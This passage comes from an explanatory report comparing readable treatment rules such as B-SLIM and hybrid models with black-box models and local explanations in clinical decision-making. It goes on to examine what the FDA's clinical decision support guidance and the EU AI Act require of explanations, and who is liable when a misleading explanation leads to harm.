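When the formula has roughly the right form, readability costs nothing here and improves accuracy, especially in small samples. When the form is wrong, more data barely helps. With the steep curve and 3,000 patients, B-SLIM's 95% intervals contained the true effect for only 39% of patients. It still ranked patients by benefit slightly better than the causal forest did. But a good ranking doesn't guarantee good advice. In this simulation the treatment helps everyone by at least 0.5 points, yet the best-fitting straight line falls below zero for about 3% of patients, who would miss out on a helpful treatment. (That last calculation is not in the paper.)

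One benchmark combined the real characteristics of 747 children with 100 sets of simulated outcomes. The average error was 1.74 for B-SLIM, which produces a readable formula, and 1.72 for Bayesian causal forest, which did better in 75 of the 100 sets. A single outcome model with treatment as one of its inputs, the kind that local surrogates usually explain, had an error of 3.11. Even a faithful explanation of that model would therefore describe much less accurate estimates than B-SLIM's formula gives.

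The researchers also compared the two methods on two randomized trials of canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, with 5,018 patients for training and 3,004 for validation. The outcome was the change in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, after a year. The methods' predicted effects had a correlation of 0.84, and B-SLIM predicted the outcome more accurately. Race, starting HbA1c and age contributed most to its contrast. Nobody knows the true contrasts in these trials, so the comparison can't show which method estimated them better.

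### A simple model for most patients and a black box for the rest

A hospital can use different kinds of models for different patients. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, first check each case against a few simple rules. If a rule applies, it makes the prediction; otherwise, the black box does. Training rewards accuracy, short rules and a large share of cases handled by the rules.

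Wang and Lin tested this on four prediction tasks, none of them medical. The table shows what would be lost by switching completely to a readable model.

| Task | Records | Accuracy of best black box | Accuracy of best readable rules or tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 86.2% | 85.0% |
| Juvenile delinquency | 4,023 | 90.4% | 88.6% |
| Accepting a coupon | 2,017 | 77.4% | 67.8% |
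| Being frisked by police | 80,755 | 70.2% | 67.9% |

For juvenile delinquency, two rules handled 80% of cases and the black box handled the rest. The hybrid's overall accuracy was 90.6%, no worse than the black box alone. For coupons and police stops, accuracy fell steadily as the rules handled more cases. The loss in accuracy from using readable rules ranges from one or two percentage points to almost ten, so neither Rudin's optimism nor the opposite view holds for every dataset.

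The two rules in the hybrid for the income data covered 72% of people, and both predicted a low income, so every high-income prediction came from the black box. A hybrid for treatment decisions might similarly give clear reasons for withholding a drug from most patients but none for prescribing it. It would also be harder to build. Wang and Lin train on the correct answer for each case, but nobody knows each patient's best treatment, so the analyst would have to use estimated contrasts instead.

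### The case for testing alone

Several critics would focus on validating models rather than explaining them. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, notes that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and argues that reliable evidence of benefit matters more than an explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, and Babic and colleagues (2021), in *Beware Explanations From AI in Health Care*, hold that local explanations can't show that an individual decision is right. The example of the helpful drug that looked harmful because of confounding supports this view, since the explanation was perfectly faithful to the model.

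But a validation study can't show that a single decision is right either. If a rule is right for 90% of patients, a doctor still can't tell from the study which patients are in the other 10%. The study also wouldn't reveal that someone mistyped a blood test result this morning, but an explanation might.

A treatment rule is also harder to test than the comparison with aspirin suggests. Suppose a rule would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 55% among patients for whom it disagrees with standard care. A trial would need about 3,100 such patients to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the rule and standard care disagree for 6% of patients, hospitals would have to assess about 50,000 people to find them.

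*B-SLIM* recommends a cheaper test that uses existing randomized trials. The analyst groups a trial's patients by predicted benefit, then compares each group's prediction with the observed difference in outcomes between its treated and untreated members. This works for any model, readable or not, but it is imprecise. In a trial with 1,000 patients split into four equal groups, the difference in recovery rates within each group would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is larger than many treatment contrasts.

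Readable rules need the same tests as flexible models, because a rule can be clear and still dangerous, as the pneumonia rule about asthma was. Readable rules are easier to retest, though, because another hospital can apply a printed tree to its own trial data without obtaining the software or sharing records.

### What would settle it for a particular disease?

The most useful evidence is each rule's value on randomized patients whose data the analyst didn't use to build it. The comparison should include a flexible model, the best readable rule and the best single treatment for everyone.

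| Finding | What it favours |
|---|---|
| No individualized rule clearly beats giving everyone the same treatment | The same treatment for everyone |
| The readable rule's value is close to the flexible model's | The readable rule |
| The flexible model is clearly better, and its local rules match its contrasts and stay stable after retraining | The flexible model with local explanations |
| The flexible model is clearly better, but its local rules are unfaithful or unstable | The flexible model without explanations, after extensive testing |
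| The flexible model is better only for a group that the analyst can identify | A hybrid |

Doctors should decide in advance how small a loss must be to count as "close". Tschernutter and colleagues suggest asking them how much benefit they would give up to make the list one rule shorter. In the HIV trial, for example, they might accept an average immune cell count 25 cells per cubic millimetre lower for each rule removed.

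Two treatment rules can differ in value only through the patients for whom they disagree, so those patients are the most useful to review. If a depth-two tree and a neural network disagree for 40 of 1,000 trial patients, the trial can't reliably show which rule is better, but a specialist can read 40 charts in an afternoon. She may find that the tree leaves out a drug interaction, or that the network's recommendations depend on a miscoded blood test.

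## What do regulators require of an explanation?

Neither American nor European law requires every treatment model to explain its recommendations. In the United States, software can avoid regulation as a medical device if, among other things, doctors can check the basis of its advice themselves. In the European Union, the AI Act requires makers of most AI medical devices to tell hospitals how well a system works, where it fails and how to use it. They must also provide information that explains individual outputs, but only "where applicable".

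### The American test

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, interprets that law in its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm commentary, reports that the agency replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026. The version described here followed on 29 January with a minor correction.

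Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, about the patient or in general.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

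Software that fails any of the four criteria counts as a device, and its maker may need the FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. The fourth criterion is therefore a condition for an exemption, not a general duty to explain. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) notes that the Secretary of Health and Human Services can, by order, remove the exemption from software that meets all four criteria but is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

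### Would a breast cancer treatment rule pass?

Suppose a company sold oncologists a rule like LI-ITR's for choosing between tamoxifen and an aromatase inhibitor. Most of the rule's inputs are single blood test results, which the FDA (2026) treats as medical information. Software that reads a file of raw genetic variants fails the first criterion, but software that takes the result of an authorized genetic test may pass. The FDA also expects accepted sources to support each input's relevance to patient care. Marital status, which was prominent in the explanation for Subject 100, would be hard to defend on that basis.

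The third criterion poses a problem for any individualized treatment rule. The FDA accepts a list of treatment options, including a ranked one, but treats a single specific treatment as a directive, which fails the criterion. It says it won't enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. Doctors consider both breast cancer drugs reasonable for many women, so a screen that showed only "tamoxifen" might not qualify for this exception. The FDA's own examples are more lenient than this wording suggests, since they include software that recommends one specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider. A safer design would rank both drugs and show the predicted outcome on each, so the doctor could also see the size of the treatment contrast.

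For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the inputs, why they matter, how to obtain them and what quality they need
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies
- relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values

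The FDA's guidance lets a developer describe the general approach as machine learning, at a level of detail that suits the user, so a neural network can qualify even if nobody can read its workings. The guidance excludes software for urgent decisions because the clinician wouldn't have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and the FDA adds that urgency makes overreliance worse. Software that recommended vasopressor doses for a patient in septic shock would probably be excluded for this reason, however good its explanations were.

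### Are a surrogate's coefficients the basis of a recommendation?

The guidance doesn't address local surrogates, but two of its examples are relevant to them. One is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It fails the fourth criterion because the clinician can't tell which inputs it uses, learns too little about the validation data, and isn't told the key variables behind the recommendation. A faithful local surrogate could supply those variables, but not most of the other missing information.

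The other example is software that ranks treatments for depression by searching a database of clinical studies. The clinician can see which patient information it uses, but it still fails because it doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show the warnings on the drugs' labels. Similar software for chemotherapy passes because it does all three. An oncologist can open the studies and judge whether they support the ranking. A surrogate's coefficients come with no such outside evidence.

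The coefficients also may not be the basis for the recommendation at all, since they belong to the surrogate and the recommendation came from another model. The FDA believes clinicians benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient. A surrogate uses different logic that gives similar answers for similar patients. As in the creatinine example, two surrogates with very different slopes can both match the model at the patient's value, but they can't both be the reason for the prediction. If the surrogate favours a different drug from the model, its coefficients are reasons against the software's recommendation.

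The most defensible reading of the FDA's guidance is that a surrogate's coefficients can form only part of the basis for a recommendation, though the FDA has not taken this position itself. A clinician can use them to see which variables mattered for a patient, provided that the developer has measured the surrogate's fidelity on both the treatment contrast and the decision, and labels the coefficients as an approximation. The clinician would still need the validation evidence.

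A developer could avoid much of the problem by letting a readable rule, such as a policy tree, make the recommendation, since the rule would then be the actual calculation. If the software always followed the expert that LI-ITR selects, that expert's coefficients would also show how the recommendation was calculated, but not how the gate chose the expert.

### What the AI Act asks of a medical device

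The AI Act's main duties apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. An AI medical device, or an AI safety component of a medical device, is high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess the product before sale. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, says this includes the vast majority of AI medical devices. But a table from the MDCG, the EU's coordination group on medical devices, excludes from the high-risk category most devices in the lowest risk class and devices that device law lets hospitals make for their own use. A treatment rule that a hospital trained on its own records and used only in its own clinics might therefore not count as high-risk.

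The current text is on the European Commission's *Article 13* page. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for its deployer, here the hospital, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The maker, which the Act calls the provider, must supply instructions that cover:

- the intended purpose
- the accuracy the hospital can expect, how the maker measured it, and what could reduce it
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
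- performance for specific groups of people, and specifications for the input data, when appropriate
- the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, where applicable
- the measures for human oversight, including technical measures that help hospitals interpret the output

The phrase "where applicable" is most naturally read as requiring makers to describe any explanations their systems produce, not to add explanations to every system. But the general duty of transparency has no such qualification. If doctors couldn't use a recommendation properly without knowing which variables drove it, the maker would need to provide that information somehow. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* states the aim of addressing concerns about opaque and complex systems, which supports taking the duty seriously.

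Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of the risk of overreliance, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The Act mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, but doesn't prescribe one. A local explanation could help a doctor interpret a recommendation, but the experiments with clinicians give little reason to assume it would also protect her from overreliance. A maker who relies on explanations for that purpose should therefore test them.

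### Does a patient have a right to an explanation?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but it doesn't cover a system just because the system is a medical device. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, except those listed under critical infrastructure. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, whereas most AI medical devices are high-risk through Annex I, which lists product laws. Annex III does include a few healthcare uses, notably emergency patient triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services, but not choosing between two breast cancer drugs.

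Where the right applies, the patient can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This doesn't have to include a list of coefficients. A triage nurse might explain that the software suggested low priority because the patient's vital signs were normal, and that she agreed after examining the patient. That explanation could be false if it relied on an unfaithful surrogate, and even a faithful surrogate wouldn't cover the nurse's part in the decision.

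Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that this gives precedence to the right to explanation in the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. That right mainly concerns decisions made solely by automated processing, so it would be harder to invoke when a doctor has genuinely considered a recommendation and chosen the treatment herself.

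### When the European rules apply

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Systems | Date the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

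The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. The delay for medical devices is one year. Article 86 isn't postponed, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk are, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before December 2027.

If a device model is already on the market by August 2028, the rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Until then, the maker can keep selling new units. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

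The duties on medical devices may also become lighter before they apply. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expresses the industry's disappointment that devices stayed under the AI Act's high-risk rules, when it had wanted device law alone to govern them. But by 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit because product laws already provide equivalent protection, and these can include Articles 13 and 14. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further, which Taylor Wessing describes as making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

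### Must every clinical AI system explain its reasoning?

Under the AI Act, makers of high-risk clinical systems must enable hospitals to interpret the output, which isn't the same as revealing the reasoning behind it, and some clinical systems aren't high-risk. Bergomi and colleagues therefore overstate the law, as others often do, when they write that any AI system used in clinical practice will have to explain its reasoning process to its users. They are right that makers can't just deliver a recommendation with no information about how to interpret it.

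The next table compares what regulators ask for with what a local explanation provides. The FDA column lists the agency's recommendations for software whose developers seek the exemption.

| Information | FDA, fourth criterion | AI Act, Article 13 | Local explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and patients | Yes | Yes | No |
| Results of testing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Performance in particular groups | Yes | When appropriate | No |
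| Required inputs and their quality | Yes | When appropriate | Names some inputs |
| Missing or unexpected values for this patient | Yes | Not listed | May expose them |
| Variables behind this recommendation | Yes | Where applicable | Yes, if faithful |

Without fitting a surrogate, a maker could provide everything except the last row for an opaque neural network. No surrogate, however faithful, could provide the test results. Makers also have some choice over which results to report. Because of confounding, the instructions for a treatment rule should report the rule's estimated value and whether that estimate comes from randomized patients, as well as the rule's accuracy in predicting outcomes.

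Neither the guidance nor Article 13 sets a minimum fidelity for explanations, but Article 13 requires the instructions to be correct and clear. A maker who described a surrogate's coefficients as the model's own reasons would risk breaching that requirement, because the coefficients only approximate the model. It would be more accurate to say so and to report the surrogate's decision fidelity.

### Who answers for a wrong explanation?

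Suppose a surrogate wrongly attributes a sound recommendation to a patient's creatinine, so her doctor rejects it and the patient is harmed. Under the AI Act, the maker is responsible for the system's design and instructions. Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, makes the hospital responsible for taking measures to ensure that it follows those instructions when using the system. Where Article 86 applies, the hospital also owes the patient the explanation, even if the maker's software generated it.

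These duties help a regulator decide which organization broke the rules, but they don't settle who must compensate the patient. The FDA's fourth criterion requires software to leave the clinician able to use her own judgement, but it doesn't assign liability when a misleading explanation has distorted that judgement. A court would have to decide under product liability and medical negligence law, and the answer could depend on whether the maker had disclosed that the explanation came from a different model.
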